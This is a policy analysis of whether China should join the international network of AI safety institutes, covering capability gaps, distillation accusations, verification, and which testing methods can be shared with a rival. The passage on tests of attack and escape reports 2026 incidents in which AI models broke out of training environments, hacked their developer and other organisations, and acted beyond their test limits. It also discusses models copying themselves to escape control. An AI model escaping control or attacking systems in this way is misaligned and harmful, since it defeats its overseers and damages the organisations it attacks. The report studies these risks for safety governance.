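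They all take part in Pax Silica, an American initiative of December 2025 to make technology supply chains less dependent on countries that might use them as leverage. The State Department said at the time that the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country. Its declaration calls for joint action against "economic coercion" and commits signatories to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security. China's foreign ministry responded that countries should not form closed, exclusive groups or divide along ideological lines.

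The declaration covers supply chains and does not forbid a joint test with a Chinese institute. But its definition of sensitive technology includes the software and "knowledge" used to produce it. A cautious official might apply that definition to some testing methods, especially those that reveal how to get better performance from a model. Britain's signature also makes it harder for Burnham to present his country to Beijing as neutral.

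### Where the two governments agree

Britain and the United States have usually made the same choice on the main international texts about AI. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul statements and the San Francisco Declaration, and both refused to sign in Paris in 2025 and stayed out of the statement led by Norway and Finland. Britain does differ in that Burnham is ready to seek global standards, but nobody has yet written a text setting them out.

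They also cooperate on defence. On the day of his UN speech, Burnham was due to announce a partnership between a British defence taskforce and the Pentagon's chief AI office, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. The partnership was meant to speed up delivery of AI systems that both countries' forces could use together.

Both governments also want officials to test powerful models before release. The September dispute was about who should see them first.

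### What each government has at stake

The two governments' interests explain much of the remaining difference. American companies own most of the leading closed models, and five American firms control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to ARY News. Global limits would therefore affect American companies most, and the United States would lose part of its lead if Chinese developers ignored them. Britain has far less to lose. Narayan said in the autumn that it lacked the energy and data centres "to build superintelligence in this country".

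Britain gains more than the United States from bringing other countries together, because a British-led agreement that includes the United States and China would carry much more weight than one among middle powers. The United States needs a broker less, since Trump can speak to Xi directly and met him three times in 2026. In a March report, Chatham House (2026) describes a more general obstacle: the United States and China both put national advantage ahead of cooperation, while middle powers struggle to keep up.

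The United States also has more to lose from leaks. If details of an unreleased American model reached China through a joint project, the developer and the US government would bear most of the damage. Britain would mainly lose American trust, and probably its early access to such models. American officials therefore have good reason to be stricter than British ones about the same proposal.

But interests do not explain every decision. American companies led the field in 2023, as they do now, yet Biden's government signed a declaration with China while Trump's rejects global control. Sunak and Truss belonged to the same party but disagreed about inviting China to Bletchley. A change of leader could therefore shift either country's policy fairly quickly.

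For now, Britain could most safely support Chinese participation in work that exposes no American secrets, such as the general guidance on testing that the network already publishes. If the members still decide by consensus, the United States would have to agree even to that.

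## Arguments for and against a Chinese seat

Few people have publicly argued for or against China joining the network. IAPS discussed the question in 2024, but most other arguments come from wider disputes over whether to trust China on AI. Those arguments need some adapting before they apply to a group that compares testing methods. A seat here means full membership, with a say in decisions and access to whatever members share.

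### Testing without Chinese developers misses risk

The argument for giving China a seat is that Chinese models are nearly as capable as the best American ones and people use them all over the world, so institutes that do not work with their makers miss part of the risk. IAPS pointed out that the network lacked several countries with developers close to the frontier, most notably China, and that no country is immune to dangers such as autonomous cyberattacks.

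The size of the gap between Chinese and American models depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index of overall ability to measure how many months Chinese models trail American ones. The American institute used nine benchmarks to assess the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, according to NIST. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking skills. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's analysis of scores on the LiveBench benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gives scores from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

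| Source | Date | Measure | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Overall ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| NIST | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subjects | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking skills of two open-weight models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Mint | October 2026 | LiveBench | 81.1 points against 83.4 |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 47 points against 65 |

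The 3% gap on LiveBench may understate the difference between the models, because the scores depend on the questions. Two models that both solve the easy questions will have similar scores, however far apart they are on the hard ones. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model scored more than a quarter below the best American one. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

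Estimates of the American lead in months agree more closely, but they are still disputed. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to current American models, while the American institute thought it was closer to the older GPT-5. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the institute saw the gap widening, whereas Artificial Analysis found it fairly steady. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that release dates understate the American lead by about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for a while. Release dates are still more useful for assessing misuse, since criminals normally cannot use an unreleased model.

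Chinese models are slightly behind American ones. If a leading American model can do something in spring, a Chinese model that anyone can download will probably be able to do it by the following winter.

The wide use of these models is less in doubt. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure leaves out companies that run the models on their own computers.

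Low prices are a large part of the appeal of Chinese models, and criminals can get the same prices as other users. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

It is harder to show that institutes miss much by working without the developers, because they can test open-weight models on their own. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the American institute to evaluate advanced Chinese models, according to NIST. CAISI (2026), as the institute was then called, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though behind the American frontier. In July it also tested Kimi K3 together with UK AISI. (NIST published that result, so the June halt on public assessments evidently did not cover every Chinese model.)

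The joint test shows how much outsiders can find out. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It also tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

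The test also shows the limits of evaluating a model without its developer's help. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests and had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. UK AISI says its July comparison probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their full abilities. A developer could help the institutes run more of their tests and draw out more of what its model can do.

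A better reason to want the developer's help is that tests before release can change what the developer publishes. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, and users can often remove the safeguards easily, though tests can still warn defenders. Outsiders could also lose what access they have. The House Homeland Security Committee said in November that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

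But a seat alone would not give anyone early access to Chinese models. The network cannot make developers hand over models, and CnAISDA is not known to have any unreleased ones to share. This argument supports agreements with Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai, and a seat only if membership would make those agreements easier to reach. Institutes will also usually have seen the same abilities in an American model first, so they would probably learn more about a Chinese model's safeguards than about new dangers.

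### Shared methods make results comparable

IAPS expected joint work on evaluations to make countries' procedures compatible and to help governments agree on what counts as adequate testing. The same reasoning can be used to argue for a Chinese seat. Institutes with different methods can give the same model different scores, and Chinese institutions mostly use their own methods. If they worked on methods inside the network, governments could compare the results.

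The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why comparable results would be useful. Its developer and the American institute disagreed about how good the model was, and The Decoder suspected the institute of having a political agenda. If a Chinese institute had run the same tests with the same settings, the two sides could at least have traced the cause of any difference in results.

Chinese testers don't need a seat to use the network's methods, however. The members publish their guidance, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses UK AISI's testing software. Supporters of a seat could reply that published instructions are not enough. In the network's pilot exercise, the three institutes had to exchange code and read the model's answers together to find out why their scores differed. But such close contact is needed only while an exercise lasts, so a temporary working group of the kind IAPS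 proposed would be enough.

Comparable scores would not produce agreement on how to respond to them. IAPS thought the network should not address how much risk is acceptable, because that depends more on values than on measurement.

### Contact gives insight and helps Chinese safety experts

In May 2026, shortly before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, Trump's adviser David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", argued for talking to China about AI. He said an initial dialogue was worthwhile "just to see how the Chinese are thinking about this" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*). He expected limited results, and he was talking about dialogue between governments, not between safety institutes.

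One argument for giving China a seat in the network is that regular technical contact would improve safety in two ways. It would show other governments what Chinese institutions test for and how well they do it. It would also raise the standing in China of researchers who worry about severe risks.

Governments already have other ways to learn about Chinese work. Chinese institutions publish results, and members of several foreign delegations attended CnAISDA's evening on evaluation in July. A joint exercise would probably show governments more, because it is hard to hide weak methods from people reading the same logs. It would also teach Chinese testers just as much about the other participants.

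The premise about Chinese experts relies on inference. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to join global discussions. If so, an invitation would show officials that the association's founders had made progress toward that goal, and might make officials more willing to listen to them.

Foreign recognition could also harm these experts. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned in September that "hostile forces" could use AI against the country's political security, and singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to the Associated Press. Researchers who work closely with Western institutes could therefore come under suspicion. There is no good evidence on which effect would be larger.

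A signal from national leaders might do more for them than a seat in a technical network. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) that Trump and Xi "just need to create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

### Exclusion feeds rival bodies

China wants a part in setting the rules for AI. If others shut it out, it will build its own organisations, which may develop tests and standards incompatible with the network's. Admitting China would avoid this split. IAPS made a milder version of this argument, writing that a more inclusive network would make regulatory fragmentation less likely.

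China has built its own organisation, WAICO, and in September Xi called on the BRICS group of emerging economies to speed up work on a global framework for AI. But there is little sign that the network influenced either move much. According to the Associated Press, some observers saw WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. WAICO also aims to train people in poorer countries, which the network does not do on any scale, so China would have had reasons to found WAICO even if it had belonged to the network.

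Beijing may, however, be reacting to all its exclusions together, in which case admission to one small technical group would hardly change its course. WAICO has also not announced any joint testing, so its methods do not yet compete with the network's. This argument for a seat is the weakest of the four, though it would become stronger if WAICO started testing models with its own methods.

### Nobody can verify China's promises

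By September, David Sacks was more pessimistic. Unlike with Soviet nuclear weapons, he said, it would be impossible to check whether China honoured any commitments on AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press. He was responding to calls to slow down AI development, which he said China had already rejected.

Applied to the network, his argument is that China should not have a seat because members must be able to rely on each other's promises and nobody could check China's. But membership involves few promises worth checking, because the mission statement lets each member decide what to share. Members can also check a Chinese institute's scores for open-weight models by rerunning the tests.

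Promises of confidentiality are harder to check. If one institute gave another a secret set of test questions and the second passed it to a developer, the only sign might be that the developer's next model did suspiciously well on them. Sacks's argument is a good reason not to give a Chinese institute such material, but it does not show that China should be kept out of work on public guidance.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a safety pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The network cannot enforce anything, so this argument applies better to a treaty than to a Chinese seat in the network. The closest the members could come to such a pact would be to share only information that a dishonest partner could do little harm with.

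The distrust is mutual. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote before the September summit that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules applied equally to its own companies.

### Members and companies would speak less freely

One argument against a Chinese seat is that the current members would share less with each other, and the network would lose more than it gained. Companies voluntarily let institutes test their models, and may refuse if the results will be shared more widely. Governments hesitate to share findings that affect national security, such as how much a model helps with cyberattacks. Institutes may also hold back elicitation techniques that a rival could use to improve the performance of its own models. IAPS described this problem of reduced sharing, although it favoured some Chinese participation.

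How much the network would lose by admitting China depends on what its members share now. There is no public evidence that all ten exchange secret tests or unreleased models. In 2024, IAPS suggested sharing methods for testing national security risks only among institutes whose countries already share intelligence, which would leave out several current members as well as China. If the most sensitive exchanges already take place in smaller groups, a Chinese seat in the full network would not affect them much.

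A Chinese seat could make ordinary meetings less useful. An institute may tell nine friendly partners that one of its tests was faulty or that a company is refusing to cooperate, but not say so in front of a rival. These conversations would move to side meetings. Members with small institutes would probably lose the most, because they have the least to offer in a private exchange.

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China and want the United States to keep its lead, but both have called for cooperation with China on safety, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that slowing AI down globally "will require cooperation with China". Neither company is known to have said what it would do if China joined the network. UK AISI has the most reason to find out before supporting a Chinese seat, because it relies on both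 companies for early access to models.

### A seat would lend China legitimacy

The Chinese state uses AI for repression, including censorship and surveillance. One could argue that a seat among the safety institutes would make it look like a responsible user of the technology, and that democratic governments should not help it do so. Nobody seems to have made this argument explicitly about the network.

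John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, comes close to a human rights objection in Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, where he describes models that American companies use as "trained by China's censorship regime". IAPS also considered human rights, and suggested associate membership for China partly so that core members would not have to work with it on subjects where their values differ.

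The premise about repression is sound at least for censorship, because Chinese regulators require developers to test for forbidden political content. The claim that a seat would improve China's reputation much is more doubtful, because China is already a permanent member of the UN Security Council and belongs to the G20, and few people outside the field have heard of the network.

Chinese membership could change what the network means by safety. Chen's warning listed threats to "political and ideological security" alongside cyberattacks. If the members drew up a common list of risks with China, they might face pressure to include political speech. They have avoided the problem so far by writing mainly about methods. If they still decide by consensus, any member could block such wording.

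Some people will object to a Chinese seat on principle, even if it has no measurable effect, because they think democratic governments should not accept a repressive one as an equal in a voluntary network.

### A small body would lose its focus

The network is small and apparently works by consensus, so each new member adds priorities and slows decisions. China would add more priorities than most. CSIS warned against admitting countries that could not contribute, and IAPS feared that a larger group might settle for the "lowest common denominator".

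Those warnings were mainly about countries with little expertise, but several Chinese institutions already run serious tests and could take on part of the work. Members could also form working groups, so that those who agreed on a project would not have to wait for the rest.

The difficulty with China would be political. Washington and Beijing would both have to accept the wording of every joint text. NIST announced February's consensus with a remark about countering authoritarian influence, and China would be unlikely to agree to a text presented that way. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, might also lose interest or leave. These risks are a good argument against giving China a say in decisions, but a much weaker one against inviting a Chinese team to a single exercise.

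### American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying

The accusation concerns distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but it becomes contentious when a company collects a competitor's answers on a large scale through false accounts or in breach of the competitor's terms.

In a memo of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he said that the company Moonshot might have run a covert platform for such campaigns, as the House Homeland Security Committee recounted that month.

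On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the companies had allegedly taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing, Defense One reports.

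Some of the most specific figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. In February it disclosed about 16 million exchanges with Chinese companies, and in September it disclosed another 151 million by Alibaba alone, according to ChinaTalk.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson rejected the accusations as unfounded smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry called them groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral and common practice, and said that American companies had distilled many Chinese models (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). It offered talks but threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

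The commerce ministry denied wrongdoing and defended distillation in general. The American side also accepts that distillation can be legitimate, as the House committees said when they opened their investigation. The remaining dispute is over whether the companies used fraudulent accounts and how much they took. In Xinhua's report, the ministry did not address the allegation about fraudulent accounts.

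As an argument against a seat, the charge needs a further premise. Chinese companies copied American models, and their government probably knew. A government that tolerates this would also let its companies profit from what its institutes learned in the network, so it should not have a seat. The last step is plausible for the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, which develop models themselves. But the companies are accused of getting their data by putting questions to American models, which they could do without any help from a safety institute. The network's public guidance would not give them another way in. (How much they could learn from more sensitive tests is a separate question.)

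Copying also gives the members a reason to test Chinese models more closely. The House committees complained that companies were repackaging American capabilities in cheaper systems without the original safety protections. If the committees are right, dangerous capabilities are spreading faster than the safeguards.

Distillation also affects estimates of China's lag. According to ChinaTalk, the think tank IFP calculated that America's advantage in computing power should put it about 13 months ahead, but that distillation reduces this lead by about 6.5 months. The evidence behind that calculation is thin. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, Chinese models could fall about a year behind, which would weaken the argument that China should have a seat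 because its models are close to America's.

### The House report of November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November. They had spent seven months on it, had taken evidence from the American companies Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, and had received classified briefings. The House Homeland Security Committee lists five findings:

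- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
- They choose the models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no competitive alternative.
- Much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities taken from American models, and American firms help supply training data.
- China distributes open-weight models as a deliberate strategy, with state support, to make other countries dependent on them.
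- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how they behave.

The committees made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

The committees drew on the September advisory, so their finding on copying is not fully independent of it. The evidence that companies use the models is firmer because some of it comes from the companies themselves. Uren calls the discussion of security risks "a bit handwavy", because any AI system might have flaws that are hard to detect. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything the models produce as untrusted and checks the model files before using them.

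On hacking, the committees say it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind. They cite an American developer's report that Z.ai's newest model could write complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. A five-month gap is within UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months, so the committees and UK AISI differ less than the committees' wording suggests.

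They also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model to attack South Korean banks this autumn. South Korea belongs to the network, so at least one member has already had to deal with the misuse of a Chinese model.

The committees' goal is to reduce American dependence on Chinese models, not to bring China into the network. But their findings support the premise that testers cannot ignore these models. Both sides can agree that Chinese models are capable, widely used and risky, and still disagree about whether to work with their developers.

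### If India joined

India has a safety institute but is not a member of the network. Checking whether an objection to Chinese membership applies equally to India shows whether the objection is to China specifically or to expanding the network.

The objection about focus would still apply to India, which would bring its own priorities and be one more government that had to agree to every text. Part of the objection about speaking freely would also apply, because every new member is another possible source of leaks. But few American officials regard India as a rival, and it takes part in Pax Silica.

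If India were seeking a seat instead of China, the copying charge would not apply, since the September advisory names only Chinese companies. The legitimacy argument would have to be based on India's own record. An Indian promise of confidentiality would be no easier to verify than a Chinese one, yet the current members accept such uncertainty from each other. Sacks's argument therefore depends more on his distrust of China than on the difficulty of verification.

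The case for admitting India would also be different. India has no developer as close to the frontier as DeepSeek or Moonshot, so the network would miss less by leaving it out.

### If China offered a model before release

Outsiders can test open-weight models without help, but only after the weights are published. That point would not apply if a Chinese developer, with its government's approval, let several institutes test a model a month before publishing the weights.

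Most of the verification problem would also disappear, because the institutes would run the tests themselves and would not have to take China's word for the results. They would still need to know that the developer later released the same model they had tested. If they had received the model's files, they could compute a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint of the files, and compare it with the hash of the published files. This would not work if the developer only let them use the model over the internet, as with Kimi K3.

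The institutes would not have to share any American model, so the accusation of copying would be a much weaker objection. Some American officials might still refuse to help a company improve a model they believed it had partly copied. Members could speak fairly freely if they ran the model on their own computers and chose which findings to pass on. A single exercise would not distract the network for long.

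The legitimacy objection would remain and might grow, because China could advertise its openness. An exercise like this also would not require a seat, since China could offer it now and the members could accept without giving China a vote.

### What evidence could settle

Several of the disputed premises are factual, and governments could investigate most of them without first deciding on membership.

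| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| How far behind are Chinese models? | Regular tests of Chinese and American models with the same methods |
| Do outside testers miss much? | Tests of one model with and without its developer's help |
| Can Chinese institutes produce comparable results? | One joint exercise on an open-weight model |
| Would companies and members share less? | Direct answers from the companies, and a trial with a Chinese observer |
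| Did exclusion lead China to found WAICO? | Chinese government records, which are unlikely to become public |
| Did Beijing know about the copying? | The intelligence behind the September advisory, if the agencies released it |

Other premises depend on values. Governments may agree that a joint exercise carries a small risk of helping Chinese developers and still disagree about whether better safety testing is worth that risk. They may also disagree about whether to cooperate with a government that censors its citizens, or whether to punish copying by refusing contact that would be useful to both sides.

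They also differ over how large a lead the United States needs. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear of losing to China influences them more than the measured gap does. Without a clear answer, both sides can cite the same seven-month gap. Supporters of a seat can argue that Chinese models are too close to the frontier for China to be left out, and opponents can argue that they are too close for the United States to risk helping China.

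## Which testing work can be shared with a rival

A government may agree that Chinese models need testing and still refuse to test them jointly with China, because the work could teach a rival something dangerous or valuable. The strength of this objection depends on what each side would share. Telling another institute how to grade an answer reveals very little, but a reliable way to draw out a model's hacking skills could be very useful to a rival.

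### How joint testing could do harm

Joint testing could improve a rival's models, because developers can use elicitation techniques to make their products better. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction improved results on many tasks. Testers value it, and some developers have since built it into their reasoning models.

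Sharing testing work can also expose secrets that aren't about AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country's digital infrastructure, experts need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would give to a rival.

A government may also want to hide how capable its own models are. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, their guide to unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, call revealing this by accident "unintended capabilities disclosure". Even if a developer shares no results, mentioning that it has started testing for a particular dangerous ability may lead listeners to conclude that its models are close to having it. A rival that learns a country is strong in cyber defence could spend more on attack, or look for a way to compete outside cyber.

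Finally, working together gives a hostile partner chances to spy and sabotage. A team with access to another institute's test systems could plant a backdoor, copy the model or tamper with the results. Guest and Williams deliberately leave out the risk that attending a meeting makes people easier targets for spies, so a meeting can be unsafe even if its topic is on their list of safer subjects.

Some knowledge is worth giving to a rival. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues think the United States could do this because both sides clearly gained from preventing an accident and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. An American institute might similarly gain from helping a Chinese one catch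 a dangerous model before its developer publishes the weights.

### How risky different kinds of cooperation are

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether any joint project on AI safety would advance the most capable AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm. They treat the first two concerns separately because a discovery that helped both sides equally would leave the leader's advantage intact but could still make AI more dangerous.

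They apply these questions to four areas of research:

- **Verification** means methods for checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used.
- **Protocols** are written procedures and best practices.
- **Infrastructure** includes shared computers and software.
- **Evaluations** are tests of what models can do and how safe they are.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
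|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can work together more easily on verification and protocols, but that governments need not avoid the other two areas. Protocols rate best because they mostly consist of common knowledge. The network's published guidance falls under protocols, and its joint exercises fall under evaluations. By these ratings, Chinese experts could help write the next guide at little risk, while a joint exercise would need more care.

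The ratings rest on the researchers' reasoning, not on measurements of how much past projects leaked. The researchers do not claim that their lists of risks and research areas are complete. They also did not assess the benefits of cooperation, so a "moderate" rating cannot show whether a project is worth doing. They wrote in April 2025, well before American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. A reader who believes that accusation might rate the chance of helping a rival higher.

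A single rating for evaluations is also too broad, because it covers very different tests. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testing a model for biased or false answers need not involve any secrets, but testing its hacking skills may. They also consider general testing software, such as UK AISI's Inspect, unlikely to expose sensitive information, although they rate that risk as moderate for infrastructure as a whole.

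### Tests of attack and tests of escape

Guest and Williams suggest dividing evaluations into those that test offensive abilities and those that test evasive ones. Offensive abilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, could help one country attack another. Evasive abilities would help a model escape human control, for example by copying itself to a server outside its developer's reach. They argue that sharing tests of evasive abilities is safer because a rival could hardly turn a model that ignores its operators into a weapon. They also note that a government may prefer its rivals to be bad at measuring their models' offensive abilities, since a country that doesn't know what its models can do will find it harder to plan an attack with them.

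Events in 2026 have made this distinction less clear. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of its training environment in July and hacked both OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month, and Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the limits of their tests. The OpenAI models escaped human control and then carried out attacks, so testing either ability may reveal a lot about the other. Guest and Williams themselves warned that research on whether a model can copy itself might help people build better agents of every kind.

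The same incidents give both countries a reason to exchange advice on keeping a test contained. Institutes could share general rules, such as cutting off internet access during a dangerous test, without describing the weak points of their own test systems.

It is also useful to distinguish measuring an ability from increasing it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts some research on dangerous abilities as an "area of mutual interest", but warns that methods for drawing out more of those abilities could be sensitive. The two are hard to separate in practice because a tester who doesn't try to draw out a model's abilities will underestimate them.

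A subject can be suitable for a general conversation between governments even if the tests themselves are too sensitive to exchange. Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats are an example. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel polled seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety. These threats were among the topics that ranked highest when he combined importance with the chance of progress. The sample is tiny and drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts.

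### The Canadian case for selective disclosure

In a 2026 post published by ISED, the Canadian institute recommends that testers be as open as possible by default. They should publish a test's aim and method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold dangerous test data, techniques that would help an attacker, and questions that developers could use for training.

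Testers can keep their questions secret and still explain how they created and checked them, describe them in general terms, and perhaps give invented examples. A Chinese institute could use this information to judge whether the test was sensible and to build a similar one.

The post distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments may see more under suitable controls, and the model's developer may need full details of its weaknesses to fix them. The post suggests that successful jailbreaking methods could be shared with trusted bodies including the network's members. If China joined and the members followed that suggestion unchanged, a Chinese institute would qualify for those methods simply by being a member. The members could avoid this by deciding on access to each kind of material separately from membership.

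Allied institutes may also want to exchange information that no general rule would let them send to a rival. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) mentions the date a company plans to start training a model, which is a commercial secret, and collections of dangerous answers that models have given, which could directly help a criminal.

The case for keeping test questions secret applies to American and European developers as much as to Chinese ones. Once a developer has trained a model on the questions, the model's score is a poor measure of how it will handle new ones. Developers can also generate many similar questions from a few published ones, so the Canadian institute argues that testers can greatly reduce the problem only by withholding a large share of each test.

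### A cyber test, layer by layer

Suppose an institute tests whether a new model could break into a company's computer network without human help. The test has several parts, and a rival would learn something different from each.

| Layer | What a rival would learn | Share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the institute worries about, and perhaps how capable it thinks the model is | Yes, in general terms |
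| Task format | How the institute turns a worry into something it can measure | Yes |
| Public tasks | Nothing it could not download | Yes |
| Private tasks | Which weaknesses and techniques the testers know about, and the answers to the test | No, only how the testers made and checked the tasks |
| Elicitation methods | How to get more hacking ability out of its own models | General advice only |
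| Transcripts | The model's steps, the testers' prompts, and text that could help train another model | In full only for public tasks, ordinary prompts and open-weight models |
| Scores | How capable the model is | Yes for released models, case by case for others |

The top three layers reveal the least, and much of their content is already public. They also seem close to the "best practices" that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say that the two countries would exchange tasks or results.

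Elicitation methods are hard to sort into those an institute can share with a rival and those it can't. Advice to give the model enough time, or to read the logs of failed attempts, helps any honest tester and is already in the network's guide. Tools an institute has built to make models better at hacking are riskier to share, because a rival could use them unchanged. Many prompts and settings fall between these two, and an institute would have to judge them one by one.

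A full transcript contains the task and the tester's prompts, so neither can be withheld if the transcript is shared. It also contains the model's output, which another developer could use as training data. In the network's cyber exercise, each model made ten attempts at 119 challenges, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt had reached the limit, the logs for one model would have held almost 3 billion tokens, though much of that would have been input. The logs did no harm in this case, because both models were open-weight. But American agencies accuse Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from closed American models, so a closed model's developer would have good reason to object to sharing its logs.

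Without transcripts, however, errors are hard to find. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) addresses a similar problem between AI companies and outside testers. A company can share only yes-or-no statements about its internal tests, or add details of its methods, or even full transcripts. Transcripts help outsiders spot misleading results but may contain hazardous information, so the paper suggests removing sensitive passages that are not essential to the result. A government could do the same before sending a transcript to a rival, but the rival would have to trust that nothing important had been removed.

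Scores can reveal a great deal about an unreleased model. A score for each type of task would also show a developer where its competitor's model was weak. For released models, the main danger is that the two sides misunderstand each other's scores. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends distinguishing a model's underlying harmful abilities from the risk that remains once its safeguards are on. One side could report that a model completed 5% of the tasks with its safeguards on, and the other could report 40% for the same model with them off, without either being wrong or hiding anything.

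The table would differ for tests on other subjects. In a test of whether a model gives biased answers, even the elicitation methods and transcripts would usually be safe to share, and the main reason to keep the questions secret would be to stop developers from training on them.

### Testing only open-weight models

The simplest way to reduce the risk is to test models that anyone can download. Nobody has to hand over a secret model, and each institute can run the tests on its own computers without access to the other's systems.

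This arrangement also lets each side check the other's results. Suppose a Chinese institute reports which of 100 public tasks a model solved, and has falsified ten of the results. Its partner picks 20 tasks at random and runs them again. The chance that all ten false results are among the 80 tasks it did not pick is

(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095.

The partner therefore has about a 90% chance of picking at least one false result. One mismatch would not prove fraud, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, but the partner could then repeat the task or ask for the log.

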